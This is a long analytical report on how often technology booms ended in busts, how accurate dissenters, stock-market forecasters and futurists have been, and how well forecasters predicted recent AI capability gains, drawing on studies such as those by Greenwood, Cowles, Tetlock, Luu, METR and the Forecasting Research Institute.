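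Shares in Bell's telephone company show how much the threshold for a bust can matter. They rose from $145 in October 1881 to $296 in March 1883, then fell to $150 by the summer of 1884. That 49% drop doesn't count as a bust under a 50% threshold, but a fall to $148 would have.

Two other teams also started from technologies and found much higher rates. Sorescu, Sorescu, Armstrong and colleagues (2018), in *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles*, ran statistical tests for bubbles on the shares of companies behind 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. They found bubbles in about 73% of cases, according to INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018). The companies' shares still beat the market over the whole bubble, including the crash.

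*What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) covers nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. It reports that about 200 of them had a boom that required building physical infrastructure, such as factories, power stations or cables, and that three quarters of those booms ended in a bust. Examples include British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak.

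The median fall of 58% covers only the booms that ended in a bust, which were about 150 of the 200 buildouts. If Gildea had share prices for every bust, about 75 buildouts, or 37% of the total, fell by 58% or more. The proportion of all buildouts whose share prices fell by at least half must then be between 37% and 75%. Warren and Gildea's short summary does not define a boom or a bust, so the three-quarters bust rate is hard to compare with other figures.

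### Why the rates differ

| Study | Cases | What counts as a crash | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwood and colleagues, America | 40 industries that doubled in two years | Fall of 40% within two years | 53% |
| Greenwood and colleagues, abroad | 107 such industries | Same | 50% |
| Goetzmann | 72 national markets that doubled in one year | Below half the boom level after five years | 15% |
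| Goetzmann | 460 national markets that doubled in three years | Same | 10% |
| Sorescu and colleagues | 51 major innovations | Statistical test for a bubble | About 73% |
| Warren and Gildea | About 200 physical buildouts | Not defined | About 75% |

Part of the gap comes from measuring losses from different starting points. Suppose a market doubles from 100 to 200, rises to 280, and then falls to 130, all within two years of doubling. It has lost 54% from its peak but only 35% from 200. Greenwood and colleagues would count this as a crash, but Goetzmann would not. He would also miss a market that halved in the second year after doubling and recovered by the fifth.

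Selection can distort the rates even more, because historians write more about booms that crashed than about booms that slowly faded. If 30 of 100 booms crashed, and historians recorded 27 of those but only 14 of the other 70, a researcher relying on their books would calculate a crash rate of 66% (27 of 41) instead of 30%.

The same arithmetic can be reversed to estimate the true bust rate from the recorded one. A recorded rate of 75% means three busts for every boom that ended well. If busts were twice as likely to be recorded, the true ratio would be 1.5 to one, or 60%. If they were four times as likely, it would be 0.75 to one, or 43%. Nobody knows how large this effect is in Gildea's data, but the list covers three centuries and depends on what people wrote down.

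Greenwood and colleagues avoid hindsight by choosing their cases with a rule that an investor could have applied at the time. For a technology sector whose shares have already doubled in two years, their crash rate of about one half is the best starting point for estimating the risk of a crash. Gildea's buildouts more closely resemble railways, power stations or data centres, so a heavy construction programme is a reason to raise the estimate somewhat, though probably not to 75%.

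### Can a sensible market produce a bust?

Investors may not have to be foolish for prices to soar and collapse. Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, built a model in which everyone is rational and share prices still trace out what looks like a bubble. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. When a technology is new, nobody knows how productive it will be. This uncertainty makes its shares worth more, because growth compounds. A company certain to grow by 10% a year will be 2.6 times as large after ten years. One with equal chances of growing by 20% or not at all will on average be 3.6 times as large.
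2. The technology is still a small part of the economy, so its failure would hurt few people. Investors who own many kinds of shares can almost ignore the risk and accept a modest return.
3. If the technology does well, companies everywhere start to adopt it. A disappointment would now hurt the whole economy at once, and owning a mix of shares no longer protects anybody. Investors demand a higher return, which pushes prices down.
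4. Historians later study the technologies that spread, and find a rise and a fall each time. Investors could not have known beforehand which technologies those would be.

The third step can have a large effect. Under the dividend formula from the 1929 debate, a share whose dividends grow by 5% a year loses half its value if investors raise the return they require from 8% to 11%, even when expected profits don't change.

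Pástor and Veronesi expect the pattern of boom and crash to be strongest when uncertainty is high and adoption is fast. They found support for this in the spread of American railways between 1830 and 1861 and of the internet between 1992 and 2005. If they are right, forecasters who predicted a crash in 1999 could not have known that prices would fall and were mostly lucky.

The main objection to the model is that busts seem to be partly predictable, while in the model nobody can see them coming. Greenwood and colleagues' warning signs forecast poor returns as well as crashes, and some of them worked in other countries. Goldfarb and Kirsch add that a rational theory does not explain why novices should make a bubble more likely, and that a clever enough story about future profits can justify any price. Evidence for the model from Britain's railway boom is also weak, since Campbell and Turner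 found little sign that wider adoption had driven prices up and down.

### Speculation first, wide use later

Carlota Perez, an economist who studied five major bubbles, divides a technological revolution into two long phases, according to HB Wealth's *Bubbles and Breakthroughs* (2026). During "installation", investors speculate and companies build infrastructure, a phase that often ends in a spectacular crash. During "deployment", the technology spreads through the economy.

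In *Kindleberger Cycles* (2021), the economist Randall Morck argues that the speculative phase of a boom might be useful. He reports that corporate research typically returns 10 to 15% a year to the company that pays for it but well over 40% to society, because other companies learn from it. Companies ignore the benefits to others and so invest too little, and government subsidies have had mixed results. In a mania, investors copy one another and unintentionally supply the missing money by funding ventures that a careful financial assessment would reject. They lose money in the crash, but the technology they funded remains.

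Railways, electricity and the internet all fit this account. But Perez includes a technology only after it has transformed the economy, so her scheme cannot show that wide use usually follows a crash. Bitcoin, for example, has crashed five times without becoming everyday money. The scheme also doesn't predict when a crash will come or offer a way to tell a revolution from a fad while money is still flowing in, so an investor cannot use it to decide when to sell.

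Morck's figures are also limited because they describe ordinary company research, which managers had at least tried to assess. The extra money invested during a mania may earn society much less, like the money that telecom companies wasted on fibre. Morck accepts that crashes do harm, and suggests that manias damage the rest of the economy less when investors borrow less to take part in them.

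## How often were the dissenters right, and did they do better than other forecasters?

Across the five booms, a bust followed every financing warning that dissenters gave before the peak. Dissenters who doubted the technology itself were wrong in every boom until cryptocurrency, when most were right. Both results depend heavily on which booms people remember. Researchers who followed forecasters through ordinary years as well as dramatic ones have mostly found that people who predict dramatic changes do worse than people who expect more of the same.

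### The combined count

The score tables for the five booms contain 40 entries for dissenters, covering 37 people and publications because Thomas Edison, Paul Krugman and Warren Buffett each appear in two booms. A technology claim counts as right if its main point held up. A financing warning is scored only if it came before the peak and was specific enough to be proved wrong, and 17 entries meet that test. Of the other 23, eight made no claim about money, eight made one after the peak, and seven pointed to dangers without making a forecast that can be scored yet.

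| Boom | Dissenters right on technology | Warnings that passed the bust test | Warnings that passed the warning-day test | Lead time | Bulls right on technology | Bulls right on money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | Five weeks and one year | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Electricity | 3 of 6 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | Two weeks | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Radio | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | Six months and three years | 3 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
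| Internet | 5 of 8 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 | Median just over two years | 3 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| Cryptocurrency | 5 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Median under a year | No claims | 0 of 5 |
| All | 19 of 28 | 17 of 17 | 16 of 17 | Median about ten months | 9 of 9 | 0 of 12 |

Robert Shiller's forecast of July 1996 is the warning that fails the warning-day test, because large American shares were still about a fifth higher at their 2002 low than when he wrote. Six of the 17 warnings came more than two years before the peak. The other 11 came within about a year of it and pass both tests.

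Three of the bulls, the early enthusiasts Higgs, De Forest and Sarnoff, made no claim about share prices. Henry Blodget's first price target for Amazon and Tim Draper's first for bitcoin were both roughly correct, and counting them would give the bulls 2 right out of 12.

Critics who called an invention useless and then saw its shares collapse are rare in the record, though they often feature in stories about booms. Only one of the 17 warnings that passed the bust test, Jamie Dimon's, came from someone who was wrong about the technology. Six came from sources that accepted the technology: the *Era*, *The Times*, *The Economist* in 1882, Jason Zweig, Julian Robertson and Buffett in 1999. Eight addressed only prices. The other two came from Krugman and Ryan Clements, who rightly doubted what cryptocurrencies could do.

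The dissenters' score of 19 right out of 28 on technology also combines two groups. Fourteen accepted a technology that most people around them accepted too, so they deserve little credit for being right. Of the 14 who doubted a technology, eight doubted electric light, alternating current, radio or the internet, and all eight were wrong. The other six doubted some use of cryptocurrency, and five of them have been right so far. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko are hard to place, because they expected the internet to keep growing but correctly denied that it was growing as fast as everyone said.

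None of the eight people who wrongly doubted an invention made a claim about related shares. Someone who cites Clifford Stoll's Newsweek column to dismiss a warning about share prices is therefore judging one group of forecasters by another group's record.

### How far the totals can move

The result of 17 out of 17 is open to dispute. Four of the internet-era bears (Shiller, Dean Baker, Jeremy Grantham and Buffett) were talking about American shares in general. Their forecasts pass the bust test on the Nasdaq but narrowly fail it on the S&P 500. Some of the other passes are also debatable.

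| Scoring | Warnings that pass the bust test |
|---|---|
| As in the combined count | 17 of 17 (100%) |
| Use the S&P 500 for the four who warned about American shares in general | 13 of 17 (76%) |
| Also fail Krugman and Dimon, because bitcoin later rose far above its price when they warned | 11 of 17 (65%) |
| Also fail Beeple, because the evidence on digital collectibles is a fall in trading and not in price | 10 of 17 (59%) |
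| Also add Mill, McCulloch and *The Times*, who doubted the railway boom of the 1830s | 10 of 20 (50%) |

The dissenters' technology score changes less. It falls from 68% to 57% if Nouriel Roubini, Eugene Fama and the New Zealand Herald's correspondent count as wrong. It rises to 75% if we don't count William Preece's error against him, since he corrected himself within about two years, and if we accept Krugman's comparison of the internet with the fax machine.

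The warnings are also not independent. Seven of them concerned the crash of 2000–02, so they are closer to one success than to seven. Treating each boom as a single result gives five successes out of five. A forecaster with only a 55% chance of being right each time would get all five right about one time in twenty, so five successes are too few to distinguish excellent forecasters from fairly good ones.

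A larger problem is that all five booms ended in a bust. If we judge forecasts only on the occasions when disaster struck, nobody can beat a person who always predicts disaster. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. About half of the industries whose shares double in two years go on to crash. If the booms that did not crash attracted as many warnings as the ones that did, about 17 failed warnings are missing from the count and the true success rate is 50%, the same as for someone who warned about every boom.

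The choice of booms has the opposite effect on the technology scores. Railways, electricity, radio and the internet all spread, so anyone who doubted them was bound to be wrong. People who doubted inventions that went nowhere were right, but they aren't remembered for it because those inventions had no boom. This small, hand-picked sample supports at most the claim that dissenters who gave financial warnings before the peak were right at least about half the time.

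### Forecasters of the stock market

One way to avoid the selection problem is to choose the forecasters first and then record everything they predict. Alfred Cowles, an American who later founded an economic research institute, was among the first to do this. The Irrelevant Investor quotes him as wanting to find people with real forecasting ability and learn which theories they used.

*Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?* (Cowles, 1933) evaluates 24 financial publications that predicted the stock market between January 1928 and June 1932, from the last part of the 1920s boom through almost all of the collapse. As a group, they did 4% a year worse than the average of random forecasts, according to Novel Investor's *Seeking the Elusive Market Oracle*. The best did little better than luck would explain.

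Cowles extended the records of 11 of these forecasters, in some cases to July 1943, in a 1944 follow-up that *Bibliographie financière* reproduces. He turned words into numbers in three steps:

1. Two readers separately graded each forecast for how bullish or bearish it was.
2. Cowles imagined an investor who put everything into shares after a fully bullish forecast, half after a doubtful one, and nothing after a fully bearish one. If the market then rose by 10%, the bullish forecast scored 1.10, the doubtful one 1.05 and the bearish one 1.00.
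3. He multiplied the weekly scores together and compared the total with that of an investor who always kept half the money in shares, which is the average of all possible guesses.

The 11 forecasters beat that investor by an average of 0.2% a year. The best was 6.0% a year ahead and the worst was 5.6% behind, an imbalance about as large as chance would produce.

Cowles also found that only 1,085 of 6,904 forecasts were bearish, although bear markets took up 98 of the 186 months. The consensus was right in every bull market and wrong in every bear market, so someone who always contradicted it would have been right in 1930 and wrong during the recovery.

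One of the 11 had a record that Cowles could trace back to 1903. Following its advice for 40 years would have returned 14.2% a year, compared with 10.9% from holding the shares in the Dow Jones index. Its forecasters followed the market's trend and tried to recognise when it had turned, whereas the dissenters in the five booms were trying to predict a turn in advance. Cowles chose this forecaster because it had the best results of the 11, so luck may explain part of its success, but he did not think luck explained all of it. Dimand and Veloce's *Alfred Cowles and Robert Rhea on the Predictability of Stock Prices* adds that one of his earlier tests compared returns without adjusting for risk. That is unfair to a forecaster who sometimes keeps money out of shares, because investors who follow the advice also take less risk.

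The largest modern count comes from CXO Advisory, an American investment research firm. Between 2005 and 2012 its staff collected 6,582 public forecasts of the American stock market by 68 commentators. In the final *Guru Grades* report, 46.9% of the forecasts were right. The grading was fairly strict, since a bullish forecast counted as right only if shares beat their normal rate of growth. Shares usually rise about 4% over six months, so a bullish six-month forecast was wrong if they rose only 1%. Only eight of the 68 commentators were right at least 60% of the time.

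Prominent bulls and bears both appear near the bottom of the list. Abby Joseph Cohen, a Wall Street strategist famous for her optimism in the 1990s, was right 35% of the time. Bill Fleckenstein, a well-known bear, was right 37% of the time. Robert Prechter had the lowest score, 21%, based on only 24 forecasts.

CXO Advisory's *Guru Grades* (2026) also has a newer scoreboard of 1,222 predictions made by 21 commentators since 2022. By 2 December 2026, 42% of these had been right. Always predicting a rise on the same dates would have been right 62% of the time, and only one of the 21 did better. Always predicting a fall would have been right 23% of the time.

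Jeremy Grantham, one of the 17 successes in the combined count, appears in both studies. He was right 44% of the time in the first. Since 2022 he has been right on 10 of 52 predictions, or 19%, and none of the 52 was bullish. His warning before the dot-com crash was correct, but someone who trusted his later warnings equally would have missed a long rise in share prices. This comparison is somewhat harsh, because American shares have risen strongly since 2022 and any bear would have a poor record over that period, as bulls would have had in 2000–02.

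The CXO grades also give a remark about next week the same weight as a forecast for next year. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues therefore reweighted the same forecasts in *Do Financial Gurus Produce Reliable Forecasts?*, counting long-range forecasts up to four times as much as short-range ones and specific forecasts twice as much as vague ones. About 63% of the commentators scored worse under the new weights. Roughly 40% still fell between 40% and 50% accuracy, as before.

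Bailey and colleagues also describe an analysis by Nir Kaissar, who compared Wall Street strategists' forecasts with the S&P 500's year-end level from 1999 to 2016. The two moved together quite closely in most years, but the strategists overestimated the index by an average of 26% in 2000–02 and by 64% in 2008, then underestimated it when the recoveries began. Like Cowles's forecasters, they failed at the turning points. Forecasters with conventional views therefore did well in most years, while the dissenters did well in the few years that people remember.

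### Tetlock's experts

The best-known study of expert forecasting dealt mostly with politics and economics. Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist, spent almost 20 years questioning 284 people who made their living by commenting on political and economic trends. One of his questions was whether the dot-com bubble would burst. Each question had three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and participants rated how likely each was from 0 to 10, as Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*.

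Tetlock's experts made some 28,000 predictions. On average they were slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than simple formulas that predicted more of the same, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock had made random guessing look good by asking hard questions and offering only a few plausible answers. Nobody could choose growth of one million per cent, for instance, so even a random answer was fairly sensible. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, partly accepts this objection but thinks the simple formulas, which beat the experts, are the fairer comparison.

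Tetlock also found large differences between experts. The better forecasters, whom he called foxes, drew on many ideas and criticised their own, while the worse ones, whom he called hedgehogs, explained everything by one big idea. According to LeCompte's review, *Expert Political Judgment*, hedgehogs typically erred by predicting too much change. This fits both Roger Babson, a bear with a Newtonian theory of the economy, and George Gilder, a bull with faith in cheap bandwidth. Bears and bulls can therefore both have this weakness.

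### People who predict rare events

Tetlock measured everything his experts predicted. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang asked a narrower question, which was how much we should trust the other forecasts of someone who correctly predicts a rare event. They used a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments, and interest rate and inflation forecasts that professionals had given to the Wall Street Journal.

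According to an interview with Denrell (2013), *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, a correct prediction of a rare event can be a sign of poor judgement. The analyst who correctly predicted the most unusual outcomes, six in all, had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed by an average of 41.5%, compared with 17.4% for the others. The most accurate forecasters overall were closest to conventional opinion.

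To see why this can happen, suppose inflation jumps in 5 quarters out of 100 and two forecasters try to predict the jumps.

| | Cautious forecaster | Bold forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps predicted | 2 | 40 |
| Correct predictions of a jump | 1 | 2 |
| False alarms | 1 | 38 |
| Jumps missed | 4 | 3 |
| Total errors | 5 | 41 |

The bold forecaster has no skill, since anyone who predicts a jump 40% of the time will catch about 40% of the jumps by luck. But anyone who counts only the correct predictions will think the bold forecaster is twice as good. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* likewise explains that forecasters who weigh all the evidence rarely predict extremes, because extremes are rare, so the people who do predict them tend to be those who overreact to a signal.

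Denrell's example of such a signal comes from the economist Sung Won Sohn, who was among the few to correctly predict high inflation in the last period of the data. Sohn credited his forecast to a visit to a Californian manufacturer that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, which suggested to him that people had plenty of money. In the two previous periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 forecasters.

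This finding weakens the case for following people who became famous for predicting one crash, but it applies less strongly to warnings about booms because Denrell and Fang studied outcomes that hardly anyone expected. A crash after a boom is not rare, so predicting one is not bold in their sense, though predicting that it will come within a few weeks is much bolder. *The Economist* in 1882 and the trader known as Algod in 2022 both did this or something close to it, but we have only one or two forecasts from each. Denrell thinks that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to reflect luck than skill.

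### Technology enthusiasts

All nine bulls who made technology claims were right, but their inventions were famous successes. To measure how accurate enthusiasts are in general, we would need to score predictions chosen without knowing which inventions worked.

Dan Luu, a programmer, scored the predictions of well-known futurists in 2022, starting with Wikipedia's list. Several had made predictions too vague or too distant to score. Of those with enough to judge, Patrick Dixon was right 10% of the time, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Their most common mistake was to assume that a trend would keep accelerating. Dixon saw that phone lines were getting cheaper and predicted that people would have a huge number of them at home by 2005, although he also expected mobile phones to spread quickly.

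Luu also took a quick look at pessimistic futurists and found that they did no better. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened a 1968 book by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. When they did not, he changed the period to the 1970s and 1980s. Luu later criticised the AI sceptic Ed Zitron for similar habits in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*.

Kurzweil's results depend heavily on who does the grading.

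| Who graded them | Predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 from his 1999 book, for 2009 | 89 "entirely correct" (82%) |
| Assessors in 2013 | From the same book, for 2009 | About as many true or partly true as false |
| Assessors in 2020 | From the same book, for 2019 | Nearly three times as many false as true |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list of his predictions | 7% correct |

The first row comes from IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* and the next two from Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Some of the gap reflects different lists and deadlines. Much of it comes from predictions that were partly right, which Luu counted as wrong because they were false as written. *Assessing Kurzweil*, a summary of the 2013 exercise, describes him as an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. "Acceptable" is too generous for the twenty-year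 predictions but reasonable for the ten-year ones, since a detailed claim about technology can be wrong in many ways and even 30% is far better than chance.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, wanted a fairer test of long-range forecasting. He asked the firm Arb Research to score Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the three most famous science fiction writers of the mid-20th century. They were famous for their stories, so nobody had selected them for being right about the future. The researchers collected about a third of the writers' non-fiction, extracted every prediction they could find, and graded how difficult each one was and whether it came true. These are the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

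| Writer | Right | Wrong | Share right | Share right on difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 32% | 6% |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would study documents and photographs on their phone screens, and that land vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground. Karnofsky concludes that the writers did about as well as thoughtful people usually do at something they have not practised. He concedes that there is no clear benchmark, so others may judge the results more harshly.

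In the Arb scores, 51% of the three writers' predictions about what a technology would be able to do were right, compared with 35% of their predictions about its effects on the economy and culture. None of the writers was forecasting share prices, but the bulls in the booms also understood the invention better than what would follow from it.

Grading these predictions involves a lot of judgement. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model rescore some of Asimov's predictions, and it matched the human graders on 7 out of 10. With that much disagreement, the difference between Asimov's 44% and Clarke's 47% is not meaningful, but Heinlein's failure on difficult predictions is too large for grading differences to explain.

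Forecasters with similar success rates can differ greatly in confidence. Karnofsky reports that a 2002 paper judged about 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, to be accurate. The researcher Luke Muehlhauser thought Kahn and Wiener were 90 to 95% confident in their forecasts. That success rate is respectable for guesses made decades ahead but very bad for near-certainties.

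### What went with accuracy

Luu found that the more accurate forecasters knew their subjects in detail. The software engineer Steve Yegge got about half of his 2004 predictions right. In the 1990s, Bill Gates and other Microsoft managers wrote memos about the coming importance of the web browser that Luu considers uncannily accurate. Luu chose these people from memory because their predictions had turned out well, so their records can't be used to estimate how often experts are right.

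The five booms suggest that expertise is not enough to make a forecaster reliable. Preece, Edison and Robert Metcalfe were among the leading experts on the technologies they misjudged. Luu gives the more recent example of Steve Ballmer, then the head of Microsoft, who said the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market.

The better dissenters each checked a specific, widely repeated number or claim. Coffman and Odlyzko did this for internet traffic, *The Economist* for electric light prospectuses and Zweig for Yahoo's share price. None of them needed a theory of history, and a reader could have repeated their work.

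Good forecasters also review their own mistakes. Yegge graded his own predictions more harshly than Luu did, and Metcalfe publicly admitted his error. Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that within ten years life expectancy would be growing by more than a year every year. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, but he had not changed his method. Babson, too, kept repeating his warning year after year.

Forecasts quickly become less accurate the further ahead they reach. According to Luu's summary, Tetlock found that expert predictions declined towards chance about five years out. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the questions in a later forecasting tournament, which Tetlock's team won, mostly concerned events between a month and a year away. People who did well in the tournament used probabilities and were comfortable with numbers. Predicting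 a crash at some point in the next five years is much harder than answering those questions, and six of the 17 successful warnings were more than two years early.

Caplan, who had criticised Tetlock's comparison with guessing, has the best record of anyone Luu reviewed. He reports winning all 23 of his settled public bets, though at least one win was lucky. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left on 31 January 2020. He mostly waits for someone to make an extreme claim and then bets against it. Luu points out that this method will never predict a big change until it is already very likely. It would have helped an investor bet against most of the bulls in the five booms, but it would also have led them to doubt in 1879 that electric light would soon reach ordinary homes.

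## How accurate have forecasts of AI capability been?

Since about 2016, sceptics and professional forecasters have repeatedly underestimated what AI models would soon be able to do. Enthusiasts have predicted the direction of progress better, but the dates they named were usually too early, and they were most wrong about how quickly AI would change people's work. Betting against extreme claims, as Bryan Caplan does, would have lost money on AI mathematics over the past decade and made money on self-driving cars.

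A capability forecast is about what a model can do, while an adoption forecast is about how many people will use it and what will then happen to jobs and output. Most of the recent argument concerns large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next, and which power products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

### How fast the models improved

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model gets right half the time. The best public model had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 METR reported that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

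When METR published its first figures, the time horizon of AI models was one hour and had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend for twenty months gives about seven hours (2^(20/7)). The horizon actually reached 27 hours, so this seemingly cautious method would have produced a forecast nearly four times too low. The horizon doubled every 4.2 months on average over that period, and METR put the latest rate at about 3.6 months. The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks, and most of them involve software. The horizon also measures tasks that a model fails half the time, so somebody needs to check its work.

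AI improved even faster at mathematics. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, expected the hardest ones to remain beyond AI for at least several years. In July 2025 Epoch added a harder fourth tier, on which the best model scored about 5%. By September 2026, fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to the technology outlet QbitAI.

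### What professional forecasters expected

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The typical forecasts were that AI would write school essays by 2026, drive trucks by 2027 and do publishable mathematical research around 2060. ChatGPT could write a passable school essay by the end of 2022. Driverless trucks began carrying freight in Texas in 2025, close to the forecast date, but AI systems were proving long-open conjectures in 2026, more than thirty years earlier than forecast.

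Short-range forecasts also failed. In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a test that uses problems from school competitions. They expected the best model to score about 13% in June 2022, but it scored 50%.

The most careful exercise was a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 169 people from June to October 2022. Some were superforecasters, who had proven records in earlier tournaments, and others were experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

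| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score achieved on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no forecast, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, compared with 0.25 for someone who said 50% every time. Those scores are very poor, but the four results are closer to one surprise than to four, because the same improvements in language models contributed to all of them. Some of the people most worried about AI were also surprised. In early 2022 the safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of an Olympiad gold by 2025 at 8%.

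The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not sceptical of inventions in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and climate experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air that year as the machines actually removed.

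Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual members beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. This resembles Tetlock's result, though the formulas did well partly because many of the questions, unlike those on AI test scores, concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses the same 38 questions and finds that participants who did well on them did not hold distinctive views about long-term dangers, so we can't use their scores to judge whose fears about the next century to believe.

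By 2025 some forecasters had begun to overestimate AI capability. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey by the website AI Digest. Respondents predicted that by the end of the year the best model would score 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but it scored 81%. They underestimated revenue, however, predicting only about half of what the leading AI companies earned.

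*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that in 2025 the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to need one or two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026 several models were statistically level with superforecasters on the institute's test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so the models were compared with people who were no longer taking part. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts, and Cowen's forecast still looks much closer than Silver's.

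The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, made 69 forecasts between 2018 and 2025, each for the following year, and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Its editors graded their own forecasts, but 48% right is believable for people who follow the field closely and try to make interesting forecasts.

### Marcus, LeCun and Zitron

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is the best-known academic critic of language models. His March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" argued that making models larger would not make them reliable, and that researchers should combine neural networks with conventional, rule-based software. The title was wrong, since the models kept improving for the next four years. His recommendation has held up better, since the strongest systems now write and run ordinary code and check proofs with conventional programs.

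Marcus did well with forecasts for a single year. At the start of 2025 he predicted that AI would not reach human-level general intelligence that year, that AI agents would remain unreliable outside narrow uses, and that AI would replace less than a tenth of the workforce. All three predictions were right, though few people had expected AI to replace a tenth or more of the workforce. He also has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about whether AI will manage at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, which makes sense only for someone more than 90% sure of winning.

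Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted on a podcast in January 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He thought no text explained this. Within about a year, ordinary chatbots were correctly answering the question of what happens to the object.

LeCun's more technical argument, from 2023, was that errors accumulate. If each word has a chance *e* of making the answer wrong, an answer of *n* words stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With *e* at 0.1%, that is 37% for 1,000 words and about 0.005% for 10,000. The arithmetic is right, as Preece's algebra was, but the argument assumes that a model never corrects a mistake. A coding agent can run its program, see a test fail and try again. If the formula described such models, they could not complete tasks that take a person a day, as some do.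 LeCun's broader view, that language models alone will never reach human-level intelligence, has no date, so it can't be scored.

Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and writes a popular newsletter, makes the most sweeping case that AI capability is limited. In a 2024 passage reproduced by the Hacker News commenter simianwords, Zitron argued that generative AI produces answers by probability, has no "intelligence" and is "inherently limited by its architecture", so it can improve only gradually. He saw no sign that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could do significantly more than it already did, and he expected models to keep making things up about as often. Much of his writing is about whether AI companies can survive financially, a separate question from what the models can do.

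In 2026, Luu reviewed Zitron's record after a Reddit post mocked some of Zitron's failed predictions. Luu suspected that the post's writer might have picked the worst ones, so Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions without specifying right or wrong ones. Luu then read or skimmed the linked posts and removed any predictions that could not be proved wrong or had to come true. The remaining predictions had generally failed. Luu also found the reasoning poor. For example, Luu saw no reason to think errors had reached a floor in 2024, when programmers could already get better code by having a model rerun it until the tests passed.

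Luu's method avoids the simplest kind of cherry-picking, but a language model is likely to list the predictions people quote most. Zitron also repeats himself, so several of the failures partly overlap. Luu admits to getting sloppy while reading long stretches of bad reasoning and thinks it "almost certain that this post has multiple errors". The review first presented one prediction as being about GPT-5, when it was apparently about GPT-4.5. Luu also left out Zitron's claim that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI did raise the money, though Zitron's critics had counted the claim as wrong. Luu thought it was too close to a certainty to deserve credit.

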